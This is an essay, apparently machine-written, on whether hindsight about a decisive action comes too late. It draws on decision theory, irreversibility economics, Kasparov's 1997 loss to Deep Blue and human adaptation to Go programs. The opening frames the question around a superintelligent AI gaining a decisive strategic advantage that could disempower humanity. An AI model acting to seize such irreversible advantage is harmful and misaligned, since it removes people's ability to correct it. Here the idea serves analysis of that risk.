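# Whether Understanding a Decisive Action After the Fact Comes Too Late

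## What hindsight can and cannot do

Hindsight is a correct understanding of an action, its purpose and its effect, gained only after the action has taken effect. In games, it is easy to gain and the delay does little harm. A beaten chess player can review the written record that evening, without time pressure, and find the quiet rook move on the twentieth turn that decided the game. The player has lost only one game, and starts the next tournament with a full set of pieces and the lessons of the analysis.

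A swordsman who falls for a feint in a duel to the death is worse off. His seconds may be able to demonstrate the feint that same afternoon, and they may understand it as well as the chess player understands the rook move. Their understanding is no help to him, though it may greatly help the next man who has to fight the same opponent.

The rook move and the feint are both decisive actions because each settles a contest, whether or not anyone sees this at the time. The two losers differ in how much they can still do once somebody has worked the action out. This difference matters to a debate about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers expect that such an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an agent or a group of agents could disempower humanity if it tried. They conclude that people would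 get a single critical attempt at making it safe, meaning one whose failure would prevent any further attempt.

### Moves that nobody on the losing side could predict

Anyone who could foresee the decisive action would not need hindsight. Against a stronger opponent, foresight fails even for careful people. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this difficulty when he tried to write a story about a mind greater than a human one. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

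Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the point with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s. A spectator who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves himself. So anyone who plays worse than the machine cannot predict all its moves. That includes its programmers, who gave up the ability to foresee its play when they built something that played better than they did. They still knew that it would try to win, and they could forecast the result of a game with more confidence than any single move. Vingean uncertainty means being unable to predict a smarter agent's moves while being fairly sure that they will succeed.

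Arbital uses an imaginary second machine to explain how this combination is possible even though a game consists only of its moves. Every turn, a person playing Deep Blue puts a probability on each of its legal moves. If there are twenty and he has no idea which it will choose, he can give each 5 per cent and his probabilities will be well calibrated. The second machine, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those same probabilities. At every turn he has the same expectations about either machine's next move, yet he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

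An unlikely move also shifts his forecast in opposite directions, depending on which program makes it. If RandomBlue makes a move he had thought poor, he concludes that it happened to pick a bad move and that he will win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, he has to assume that the machine compared it with every alternative and rated it highest, so the move is probably better than he thought and his own position is probably worse.

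A weaker player who sees a baffling move from a stronger one has reason to suspect trouble long before he can identify it. His suspicion is only as well founded as his belief that the opponent is stronger. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* mentions programs that are less competent than people overall but still surprise them, because the programs search among possibilities that humans find hard to handle. The difficulty disappears in a small enough game. A person who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can draw against a perfect player, as long as the contest stays within the game.

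In chess, both sides know the rules, so a player who is shown the winning line can check it, reply by reply, until he agrees that it wins. Arbital describes a harder condition, strong cognitive uncontainability, in which an agent can win by means that people would not recognise as working even if someone showed them beforehand. Its example is an eleventh-century household that wants to cool its home. The family would understand a proposal to bring water from the river and run it over a surface nearby. But if they were given a sketch of an air conditioner, no amount of study would lead them to expect cold air from it, because they do not know how the pressure of a gas is related to its temperature.

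The example depends on nobody running the air conditioner for the family or explaining it to them. If someone ran it, the family would feel the cold air within a minute and know that it worked, though they might need years of physics to learn why. Seeing it work before understanding it does no harm, because anyone who dislikes the draught can switch it off. But if the first run of something can't be undone, the only demonstration that would have convinced the doubters is that first run.

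It is debatable how many real contests resemble the air conditioner more than the chessboard, and the answer depends on how completely people know the rules of the domain. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls human psychology a rich domain and holds that rich domains are more likely to contain undiscovered rules. Surprises are less likely in well-understood domains; few chemists, for example, worry that a cleverer colleague will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

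### Three uses of hindsight and four times

People who understand a decisive action after the fact can use that understanding to restore the position, warn others, or do better in the next contest. Each of these depends on something different having survived the action.

Restoring the position depends on the correction window, the time after an action during which somebody can still undo its effect or counter it. The simplest way to undo an effect is a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the action. Rollback requires little understanding. A writer who opens a document and finds a page of gibberish can go back to yesterday's version without ever learning which keystroke did the damage. Countering an action usually requires much more. The rules of chess forbid taking a move back, so the player facing the rook move has to see the threat before he can find a reply that meets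 it.

A warning can still help after it is too late to counter the move, and even after the loser is dead, as with the duellist's seconds. But someone must still face the same move, and the warning must be believable and reach that person in time. It also loses its value if the opponent changes methods. To do better in the next contest, the loser must survive with enough left to compete, and the next contest must be similar enough for the lesson to apply. Tournament chess is designed to meet these conditions, which is one reason it makes hindsight look more useful than it often is.

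Four times determine which uses remain open in a given case:

- when the action took effect
- when someone on the losing side noticed that something had happened
- when someone understood it correctly
- when the correction window closed

In the chess example, the rook move takes effect on move 20, and the player's last chance to save the game is on move 22. He notices that his position is uncomfortable on move 26 and understands why that evening. By then his analysis can help only in his next game and the games of people he tells. Had he felt uneasy on move 21, he would have had one chance to find the right reply, whether or not he fully understood his opponent's plan. In other cases there is no time to respond, because the effect is irreversible as soon as it occurs. The timing is also seldom as clear as in a chess game. Understanding often arrives in pieces, and people may spend years satisfied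 with a false explanation, which does not count as hindsight.

An action is irreversible if it has an effect that nobody involved can undo at a bearable cost. Without the reference to cost, the word would mean very little, because every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way, as Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. A man who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD work on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of farmers clearing a primary forest. A secondary forest may later grow in its place that looks just like the old one but has a different ecology.

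Graham-Tomasi (1993) defines irreversibility and flexibility precisely in *Quasi-Option Value*. A position is perfectly irreversible when every available choice leads to the same next state. One position is more flexible than another if, for any given expense, it allows a move to a wider set of new positions. By that standard, a correction window usually narrows before it closes, as the remaining remedies become fewer and more expensive.

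### What knowledge is worth to a choice

Decision theorists value knowledge by how much it improves choices. Suppose a person has to pick one of several acts without knowing the true state of the world. If he picks now, he gets the expected value of the act that looks best on his present beliefs. If he can first see the result of a free experiment, he will pick the act that is best given that result. The value of waiting is then the average of the best act's expected value under each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result.

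The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the informed choice is never worth less in expectation than the uninformed one. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof and adds that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version on two unpublished manuscript pages in the 1920s. The two values differ only in the order of two operations. The uninformed chooser averages over the possible results and then picks the maximum, while the informed chooser picks a maximum for each result and then averages:

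E[max U] ≥ max E[U]

Choosing with information is worth the same as choosing without it when every possible result would lead to the same act, or when the person already knows the result. Otherwise the informed choice is worth more. So knowledge that can no longer change a choice is worth nothing to that choice, though it may be worth something to another. Decision analysts include this timing in their definition. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* defines the value of information as the benefit of learning how some uncertainty turns out "prior to choosing".

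Skyrms also states the theorem's assumptions, two of which bear directly on hindsight. First, the acts open to a person after the experiment must be equivalent to those open before it. Someone who has taken an irreversible action can no longer choose not to take it, so the theorem does not guarantee that knowledge will be valuable to him. Second, the experiment must not change the state of the world in any relevant respect. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this condition with a film in which Abbott tells Costello to keep a match dry. Costello lights the match to check that it is dry, which uses it up before they need it.

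The person also has to draw the right conclusion from the result and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a "compulsive loser" who learns correctly from the experiment and then chooses the worst act on the list. An organisation fails in a similar way when it commissions an excellent inquiry and then carries on as before.

### A worked example

A hypothetical plan gains 10 units with probability 0.9 and loses 100 units with probability 0.1. The table gives the expected value of several ways of handling it.

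| Course of action | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the plan alone | no gain, no loss | 0 |
| Act at once, with no undo | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 | −1 |
| Act at once, with an undo that limits the loss to 5 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 8.5 |
| Review first, at a cost of 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 | 8 |
| Act at once, with understanding inside the window with probability q | 9 − 0.1 × [5q + 100(1 − q)] | −1 + 9.5q |

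Without an undo, acting at once is slightly worse than doing nothing, and later analysis can't improve the result because the 100 is already lost. With an undo, understanding the failure saves 95 each time the plan goes wrong, or 9.5 on average. Reviewing first is nearly as good, at 8, provided the reviewers always recognise a bad plan and drop it. It scores half a point less than acting with an undo because reviewing brings a small loss every time, whereas undoing brings one only after a failure.

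The undo keeps that lead only if people use it in time. Here q is the probability that, when the plan fails, somebody understands the failure in time to correct it. Acting at once beats doing nothing when q is above about 0.11, but it beats a reliable review only when q is above about 0.95. If people reach the undo in time in nine failures out of ten, acting at once is worth 7.55, which is less than the review is worth. Where a rollback is available, people may only need to notice the failure, and q will be higher than if they first had to work out what went wrong.

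Reviews are fallible too. If the reviewers recognise a bad plan with probability r, reviewing first is worth −2 + 10r, which is 8 when they never miss one and 7 when they miss one in ten. With a strongly uncontainable plan, they are like the eleventh-century family with the sketch, and r may be close to zero. The review then lowers the value by 1 without changing the decision. They would do better to refuse every plan they cannot understand, although they would lose the good ones too.

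Without a review, the best option is to do nothing, which is worth 0. With a free and reliable review before the act, the informed choice is worth 9, so the review is worth 9 by Good's measure. If the same review arrives a day after the act, and the act cannot be undone, it is worth 0 to that decision.

If the contest is repeated and the first failure teaches a lesson that halves the chance of failure, from 0.1 to 0.05, each later round is worth 4.5 instead of −1. The lesson adds 5.5 a round for someone who would have kept playing anyway, and 4.5 for someone who would otherwise have stayed out. At 5.5 a round, it takes nineteen more rounds to recover the 100 lost in the first failure. If the first failure ends the series, every attempt was a critical attempt, and the lesson is worth nothing to the loser because there are no later rounds. Another player with his own series can still gain 5.5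 a round from the lesson if the warning reaches him.

If people learn the same lesson from an early near miss with a loss of only 5, one further round makes up for it. How useful hindsight is therefore depends largely on whether people can learn what they need to know about large failures from small ones, which can't be determined from the arithmetic.

### The economics of irreversible choice

Economists worked out much of this reasoning for the case of land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wilderness when nobody yet knows what it is worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions more often than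 they should, because they ignore the fact that they will know more later. This holds even for planners who do not mind risk.

In an OECD example, the owner of a forest can clear it for farmland or keep it, and after waiting one period will learn whether it contains something valuable, such as useful genetic material. If the owner waits, keeping the forest yields 320 if it does and 60 if it does not, while clearing it yields 140 either way. An owner who waits can therefore keep the forest in the good case and clear it in the bad case. An owner who clears at once gets the same amount whatever the research finds. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, prove more generally that after full development in the first period, total value does not depend on what anyone learns afterwards.

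Quasi-option value is the extra value that waiting gains from the prospect of learning. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of postponing the irreversible act when one expects to learn something in the meantime, minus the value of postponing it when one does not. This difference is never negative. For the plan that gains 10 or loses 100, a free and reliable review adds a quasi-option value of 9. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole, because quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has kept the choice open. Some of his conclusions need modification when development can be partial rather than all or nothing.

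Fisher and Hanemann calculated the value of learning more before deciding in a partly hypothetical example about a wild perennial relative of corn that botanists found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They assumed that developing the land would bring expected future benefits of $3.111 billion, against $0.763 billion from preserving it. Even so, the chance to learn more first was worth $0.328 billion. On their figures, development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

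There is less evidence from actual decisions. The OECD found only a handful of studies, including a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues. In that study, uncertainty justified more conservation, but the effect mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

Irreversible action can still be right. When the economist A. Myrick Freeman challenged the theory, Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, answered by quoting Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an act, which one then weighs against its costs in the usual way. A large enough gain today can outweigh the value of anything one might learn by waiting. The OECD notes that waiting is pointless when no further information will resolve the ignorance.

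Waiting can itself be irreversible. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where governments may be unable to recover the money they spend on controlling emissions, which is a reason to wait, but may also be unable to reverse the warming that occurs in the meantime. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and suggests that early precautions against climate change may be the better way to keep future choices open. Paying for them is like buying an option that one may never use. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns more generally that a person who holds back may miss an opportunity that does not return. Delay is even riskier in contests because the opponent keeps moving, and a chess player who insists on understanding everything before he touches a piece will lose on time.

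Some knowledge comes only from acting. Freeman raised this objection, and Miller and Lad raised it independently. If an oil company must drill to find out whether a field off the Californian coast is worth exploiting, the prospect of learning is a reason to drill. Fisher and Hanemann accept the logic and call this "dependent learning", but they doubt that it is typical of the decisions they have in mind, since biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anybody clearing its habitat.

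They add that whether understanding comes too late depends heavily on how large an action it takes to get the information. Freeman assumed that any development, however slight, would reveal everything. If so, a small trial is enough. An exploratory well costs far less than an oil field, and if it comes up dry, the company can stop there. Costello had no small trial available, because testing the match meant burning it.

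## Chess: Kasparov against Deep Blue, 1996 and 1997

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played two six-game matches against Deep Blue, winning the first in Philadelphia in February 1996 and losing the second in New York in May 1997. In both matches he lost an early game, so he had time to use whatever he learned from the loss. What he learned helped him win in 1996, but in 1997 he misread his opponent, and even what he correctly learned about his loss made the remaining games harder for him.

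### 1996: a loss that taught him how to win

Deep Blue won the first game of the 1996 match, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion under tournament conditions. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that Kasparov took the defeat as a wake-up call. He studied the program's play, found weaknesses in it, and won the match 4–2, with three wins and two draws in the remaining five games. In the last game he relied on slow, long-term planning, which the program handled badly. By the end its pieces were jammed in a corner and it could do little except move its king back and forth. Kasparov's understanding came too late for the first game but in time for the second, which he won the next day, and for the rest of the match.

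IBM's engineers also learned from the match. They spent most of the following year on the program's evaluation function, which scores the positions where the search stops. From August 1996 a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, worked full time testing the machine and improving its chess knowledge. The new version examined about 200 million positions a second, twice as many as the old one. IBM did not let Kasparov see any of its games.

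So by May 1997 the machine Kasparov had learned about the year before no longer existed. Few experts allowed for this. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, commentators unanimously predicted an easy win for him, and one expected him to win every game because of what he had learned in the first match. Kasparov prepared with similar assumptions. In an essay for *Time* that Schaeffer and Plaat quote, he wrote that he had followed the usual advice for playing computers, which was to avoid early clashes, play slowly and wait for the machine to make positional mistakes. He considered it bad luck that this "worked perfectly in Game 1", because it never worked again.

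### Why move 37 astonished him

Chess players name each square by a letter and a number, and each piece except the pawn by a capital letter. 37.Be4 means that on move 37 White moved a bishop to e4. Three dots after the number, as in 45...Qe3, mark a move by Black.

Deep Blue had White in the second game, on 4 May. Kasparov chose a cramped, passive opening, hoping that a blocked position would leave the program without a plan. Instead it slowly built pressure on one side of the board. At move 36 the grandmasters watching expected it to move its queen to b6 and start taking pawns. In the line they predicted, which The Independent printed, Kasparov would have lost two pawns but could have pushed his e-pawn to e4 and made his pieces more active. Deep Blue first exchanged a pair of pawns and then played 37.Be4, which put its bishop in front of the pawn he wanted to push.

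Kasparov was sure that computers took material when they could see a way to. In the radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, his aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov had laid the kind of trap that computers always fell for. Deep Blue passed up the pawns and took away Kasparov's only active plan, which he thought only the best human players would have done. In the *Time* essay, he credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger".

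The program's log contains a plainer account. Deep Blue searched every line to a certain depth, scored the results in hundredths of a pawn, and then searched again one step deeper. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the rival program Crafty, posted the log entry for move 37 in a forum discussion. The figures below are his, from *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, with the scores converted to pawns.

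| Depth of search | Score of 37.Qb6 | Score of 37.Be4 | Seconds elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.53 | not preferred | 9 |
| 10 | 0.55 | not preferred | 33 |
| 11 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 182 |

For the first half-minute, Deep Blue's top choice was the queen move that Kasparov expected. At the next depth, that move lost much of its value. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the search had found that Kasparov would get good compensation for the pawns, whereas the bishop move kept White's gains without giving him any. The program switched to the bishop move, which now led by a twentieth of a pawn, and played it when its time ran out after 199 seconds. Schaeffer and Plaat say the search took roughly 15 minutes, when the normal allotment was three, but the 199 seconds comes from the machine's own log and is more likely to be right.

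The move, 37.Be4, was also less exceptional than Kasparov believed. In *Deep Blue*, a forum thread with Corbit and other computer-chess enthusiasts, one contributor tested Rebel 8.0, a 1996 program for ordinary PCs, on an emulated old computer, and it chose the move after an hour. An old version of Fritz, from the company of Kasparov's adviser Frederic Friedel, did not find the move, so Kasparov may have based his idea of what computers could do on an unrepresentative program.

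Later programs differ on how good the move was. Stockfish 14.1 puts White 2.28 pawns ahead after the bishop move and only 0.64 ahead after the queen move. When Kasparov wrote about the game twenty years later, the engine on his laptop rated the two moves almost equal.

### A resignation in a drawn position

After move 37, White's queen and rook broke into Kasparov's position. On move 43 he gave a check, almost out of spite by his own account, and Deep Blue moved its king towards the centre of the board instead of the corner. On move 45 it played its rook to a6, attacking his queen. Exchanging queens would have left him in a hopeless position. He saw that he could instead give up his bishop for a few checks against the exposed king, but he did not work out where they led. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, quoted at length in Leto's *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, he explains that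 computers are especially good at calculating long series of checks. After such a powerful game, he found it inconceivable that Deep Blue would let him chase its king into a draw, so he resigned and left the building.

A chess player may resign at any point, and strong players usually do so once they judge a position lost, to avoid hours of pointless defence. Resignation ends the game at once. The opponent gets the full point even if the resigning player misjudged the position, and later analysis cannot change the result.

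Kasparov had probably misjudged the position. A player in check must deal with the check immediately, so an opponent who can keep giving check never leaves him a free move with which to win. This is called perpetual check, and it often saves a player who would otherwise lose. Once the same position has occurred three times, either player can claim a draw, which gives each half a point.

In the final position, Black could have played 45...Qe3 and let White take his bishop with 46.Qxd6. The quiet move 46...Re8 then leaves White's bishop under attack and his king short of shelter. The Independent's *Chess* column gave the main line a few days later. If White saves the bishop with 47.Bf3, the black queen checks on c1, d2, c1 again and f4, and White cannot escape the repetition. If White plays 47.h4 instead, Black loses if he takes the bishop. He must find 47...h5, which works only because it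 prepares a queen check on g4 at the end of a long variation.

People on the internet found the draw within hours. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists a newsgroup post titled "Kasparov misses a draw with Qe3!" from the day of the game. By the next morning, Kasparov's team had checked the analysis and were discussing whether to tell him. He remembers hearing about the draw from his trainer, Yuri Dokhoian, as they walked to lunch down Fifth Avenue. Schaeffer and Plaat write that the team waited until he had drunk a glass of wine before telling him. According to both accounts, he had never resigned a drawn position before.

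If the final position was a draw, Kasparov's resignation decided the game, not 37.Be4, which the spectators had treated as the decisive action. He could still have played on until he resigned, and he learned of his mistake less than a day later. He lost the match 3½ to 2½, so the half point from a draw would have tied it if the other games had ended the same way.

The news also hurt him. Kasparov writes that he felt as if he had lost the game twice, and that shame over the resignation made it almost impossible to play. Good's theorem on the value of free information does not cover such a case, because the news itself changed Kasparov's state with four games left to play. It would have been reasonable for his team to keep it from him until the match was over, but they had no chance of keeping him away from the newspapers.

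### Whether the final position really was a draw

In *Deep Thinking*, Kasparov writes that best play would have held the draw, and he calls some of Deep Blue's last moves blunders. When he writes earlier that "it was all over" once the rook attacked his queen, he is describing what he thought at the board. Some chess enthusiasts have mistakenly reported that the book calls the final position lost.

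During the third game in 1997, C. J. Tan of IBM's team came on stage and announced that Deep Blue, given 45...Qe3 to consider, had also evaluated the position as a draw after several minutes. The drawing line had been slightly too long for the machine to find when the position arose in play. Hyatt recalled that he and several others spent a whole night running every computer they had before they could convince people of the draw, and that at least two programs found it after nearly 24 hours of calculation.

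Other analysts have since challenged the result. In 2007 one of them used the program Rybka to find an improvement for White, 47.Qd7+ Re7 48.Qc6 Qxe4 49.d6, which attacks both Black's queen and rook. If Black replies with the obvious check on d3, he no longer has a perpetual check. Ten years later MikeGL, in *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, tried the line on Stockfish 8, which found 49...Qb1+ followed by the capture of a pawn on f5 and scored the position as exactly equal. Another contributor found a second way for Black to draw. Tsvetkov, in the same discussion, still insisted that White wins in every line. Uri Blass doubted that Black can force a draw and suggested that programs showing equality were merely counting the pieces.

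The evidence favours a draw, because every winning attempt so far has had a good reply, but nobody has proved it. Twenty pieces remained on the board, far too many for the databases that solve simple endings exhaustively. It is also unclear where Deep Blue went wrong. Many commentators blame the king move on move 44, but analysis with Stockfish 8 suggested that White still had stronger choices than the rook move on move 45.

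This uncertainty makes the resignation look a little less foolish. Several computers took all night to confirm the draw, so it was not easy for a tired man to find, although it is likely to seem easy to anyone who has seen the answer. Kasparov's mistake was to stop looking. He was confident he would have played on against a human in the same position.

### The random move in game 1

Some accounts trace Kasparov's excessive respect for the machine to the end of the first game, on 3 May. He was winning easily when, on move 44, Deep Blue moved its rook to d1, which lost immediately. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's designers, explains in *Behind Deep Blue* that the program had selected rook to f5, which would have prolonged the game, but a bug in its handling of the clock made it play d1 instead. The same bug had made a smaller version of the machine give away a pawn in a training match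 against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. Joe Hoane, another of the engineers, fixed it that night.

Murray Campbell, also one of the designers, told the story to the statistician Nate Silver, who published it in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Silver argues that Kasparov could not make sense of such a bad move and took it as a sign of superior intelligence. According to *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, a radio series from the University of Houston, Kasparov supposedly concluded, with the help of his own computer, that Deep Blue was trying to tempt him into a long, losing sequence of moves and that the apparent blunder showed how deeply it was thinking.

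For one move, Deep Blue had effectively become Arbital's RandomBlue, so this conclusion, though natural to draw about a strong opponent, was mistaken. Experts can make the same mistake. When Hyatt first heard about the bug, he dismissed the story as nonsense and suggested the rook move might have been the best one the program could see. He changed his mind after another forum member quoted Hsu's book.

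There is much less evidence that Kasparov himself was misled in this way. Campbell told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up trying to find the logic behind the move. He presented the effect on Kasparov's later play as a theory, and added that nobody would know unless Kasparov spoke about it. Kasparov then replied through Greengard that the idea was ridiculous and that the move had not affected him.

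His denial fits the other evidence. He came down to the auditorium in high spirits after the first game. In *Deep Thinking* he recalls leaving the second game and wondering how "the time-wasting computer from game one" could have played so well, which would be an odd description if the first game had convinced him that it had extraordinary foresight. He wrote this twenty years later and had reasons to protect his pride, but his essay in *Time*, published within weeks of the match, also traces the damage to the second game.

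Retellings have also muddled the story. In *Wired*, Finley quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan on the "incredibly refined move" that unsettled Kasparov, then reports that a bug produced it. Seirawan was evidently describing the bishop move in the second game, since he praised it for cutting out counterplay. According to the log, an ordinary search produced that move.

### What his false explanations cost him

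Kasparov's mistaken account of the bishop move is much better documented. After the third game he told the audience that he knew how computers played, and could not understand how a computer could find 37.Be4 and then miss a simple draw by perpetual check. He suggested that human players might have been making some of the moves. Programmers were not puzzled, because Deep Blue could search far enough ahead to find the advantages of the bishop move but not quite far enough to find the draw.

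IBM could have cleared up the matter with the log, which showed the queen move's score falling. Kasparov asked for the printouts but had not received the complete set when he wrote his essay for *Time* after the match. As The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (2017) recounts, IBM released the detailed logs only after it had decommissioned the machine. IBM had had the correct explanation since the afternoon of the game, but Kasparov played the other four games without it. In *Deep Thinking* he finally apologised to the Deep Blue team. He added that he might have played differently if he had known during the match that the machine was strong but often inaccurate, though he wasn't sure.

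Kasparov's mistaken idea of the machine hurt him most clearly in the second game, when he assumed it had seen every check and resigned. Its effect on the later games is harder to establish. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he looked beaten after the fourth game, when the score was still level, and that his play in the fifth lacked energy. According to The Independent, the fifth game did more to break his spirit than the second.

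The moves show less of a collapse. Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, analysed the match with a much stronger modern engine and found no serious errors by either side in the third game. Commentators had believed that Kasparov missed a win in the fourth, but the engine found a defence for Deep Blue, and the logs show that Deep Blue had found the same defence during the game. Albert Silver (2015), in *Komodo 8*, found a clear missed win only in the fifth game, when Kasparov moved his knight on move 44 instead of giving check with his rook, and human champions also miss such chances when they are in good spirits.

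On move 7 of the sixth game, Kasparov advanced a pawn to h6, which let Deep Blue sacrifice a knight and wreck his king's position. He resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat believed that he had simply played two familiar moves in the wrong order. In 2018, in a remark reproduced on the Chessprogramming wiki, Kasparov said that he had known about the sacrifice but expected the machine not to play it, because machines did not give up a piece unless they could calculate a concrete gain. But IBM's team had put the move into the program's opening library, so Deep Blue did not have to calculate it.

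If Kasparov's later account is accurate, he lost the last game because he underestimated the machine. That doesn't fit well with the theory that a random move had left him in awe of it for the whole match. It suggests he returned to his old picture of how computers play, a week after the second game had given him good reason to abandon it. Schaeffer and Plaat explain the defeat without much psychology. They write that Deep Blue made fewer and smaller errors than in 1996, while Kasparov had prepared badly and kept choosing openings he had little experience with. Even so, they believe he played the better chess overall but failed to take his chances.

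Kasparov wanted to use what he had learned, as he had done in 1996. In *Time* he challenged IBM to a ten-game match that autumn and asked to see the records of ten of the machine's games in advance. IBM declined and retired Deep Blue. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, Kasparov wrote that he would have liked his chances in 1998 if he had been better prepared, although he thought it was only a matter of time before computers were superior. In 2003 he played serious matches against two commercially available programs and tied both.

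## Go: what people and programs learned from lost games

Kasparov had at most a few days to use what he learned from a lost game. Professional Go players have had ten years to learn from AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the best players in 2016, and researchers have measured their progress over millions of moves. Programs have also had lost games to learn from. In 2022, Go programs far stronger than any human began losing to a simple trick, and the developer of one of them tried to train the weakness out.

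In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move, but a player can capture an opponent's connected group by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. A group is often doomed long before anyone captures it, and good players recognise this early and play elsewhere. A game record can therefore show both when a group became doomed and when its owner realised it.

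### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo by combining a search that looked ahead with neural networks that proposed moves and estimated the chance of winning. In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol of South Korea, who had won 18 international titles.

The most famous move of the match was move 37 of the second game, on 10 March, when AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. Professionals avoided such moves so far from the edge because they seemed to give the opponent too much territory along it. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance that a human would play the move at about one in ten thousand. Commentators on the English-language broadcast suspected a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied. Fan Hui, a European champion who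 had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, also found the move odd at first but came to admire it during the game. Others changed their minds later in the game, as the fighting spread and the stone turned out to be well placed.

Everyone noticed the move at once, and some experts had a fair idea of its purpose within the game. It is harder to say that the move decided the game, because the most astonishing move need not be the decisive one, and Lee had 87 more turns before he resigned.

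Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March, with a surprise of his own. On move 78 he wedged a white stone between two black ones in the centre. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, reported that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply on move 79. By his account, the program still put its chance of winning at about 70 per cent at that point, and the estimate did not collapse until about move 87. AlphaGo had therefore played several more moves based on a false assessment. Later analysis suggests that the best reply would have countered the wedge.

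Both sides spoke of the game as a lesson. Fortune (2016) reported that Lee admitted underestimating the program, and that Hassabis called AlphaGo's defeat a valuable way to find weaknesses his team needed to fix. Lee lost the fifth game, while improved versions of AlphaGo went on to beat leading professionals in game after game until DeepMind retired the program in 2017.

### Nineteen months without much improvement

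AlphaGo's game records baffled professionals, and in May 2017 DeepMind added 50 games that the program had played against itself. Professionals argued at length about the reasons for its moves, but they couldn't check what it would have done if the opponent had replied differently. That changed in October 2017 with the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program that anyone with a good computer could run. With analysis tools built on such programs, players could enter any position and see the candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the continuation the program predicted. They could also try their own ideas and see how the program refuted them.

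Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, tested how much each of these two kinds of material had helped. They collected about 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between January 2014 and March 2020. For each position they had Leela Zero choose a move, and then used its estimates of the chance of winning to compare that move with the one the human had played:

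gap = value after the program's move − value after the human's move

If a player would have a 52 per cent chance of winning after the program's move but has a 49 per cent chance after his own, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap over all moves was 3.49 points and the median was 1.68, so most moves were little worse than the program's and a minority were much worse.

The gap barely changed between AlphaGo's victory over Lee and the release of Leela Zero. It then fell markedly, but mainly in the first 50 moves. Between moves 51 and 140, where the gap was widest, the curves from before AlphaGo and after Leela Zero coincide. Shin and colleagues suggest that the middle of a game may be too complex, and vary too much from game to game, for players to draw general principles from it.

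A fall over time might have many causes, so the researchers looked for professionals who had missed the new programs. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military before they turn 29. Most who were serving were confined to base, with little free time and no powerful computer. The researchers compared players who were in the military for at least six months when the programs became available with players who were not.

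Between AlphaGo's debut and October 2017, the gap fell by 0.076 percentage points more for players outside the military than for soldiers (standard error 0.133), a difference indistinguishable from zero. After October 2017, it fell by 0.278 points more (standard error 0.094). These figures are averages per move. Each player makes 25 of the first 50 moves, so if the later reductions simply add up, they total about seven percentage points by the end of the opening.

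Soldiers also play fewer tournament games, which might weaken their play. So the researchers ran the same comparison on players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, and found no significant effect of service (0.081 points, standard error 0.090). Access to the programs is therefore the most likely explanation for the difference, although the groups were small and not randomly assigned.

Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from the program's reasoning and not from its bare actions. The evidence that they learned from the reasoning is stronger than the evidence that they didn't learn from the actions. After October 2017 players could see the analysis behind a move, but they could also play against a program at home whenever they liked and use it to analyze their own games, and they had had another year and a half to absorb AlphaGo's play. The study can't separate the effects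 of these changes. It also measured players' moves with Leela Zero, the same program they were learning from, so a player who picked up its habits would score better even where the habit was only a matter of taste. Winners did have smaller gaps than losers in the same data, 3.43 points against 3.88, so the measure captures some real skill.

### Better moves that nobody had copied

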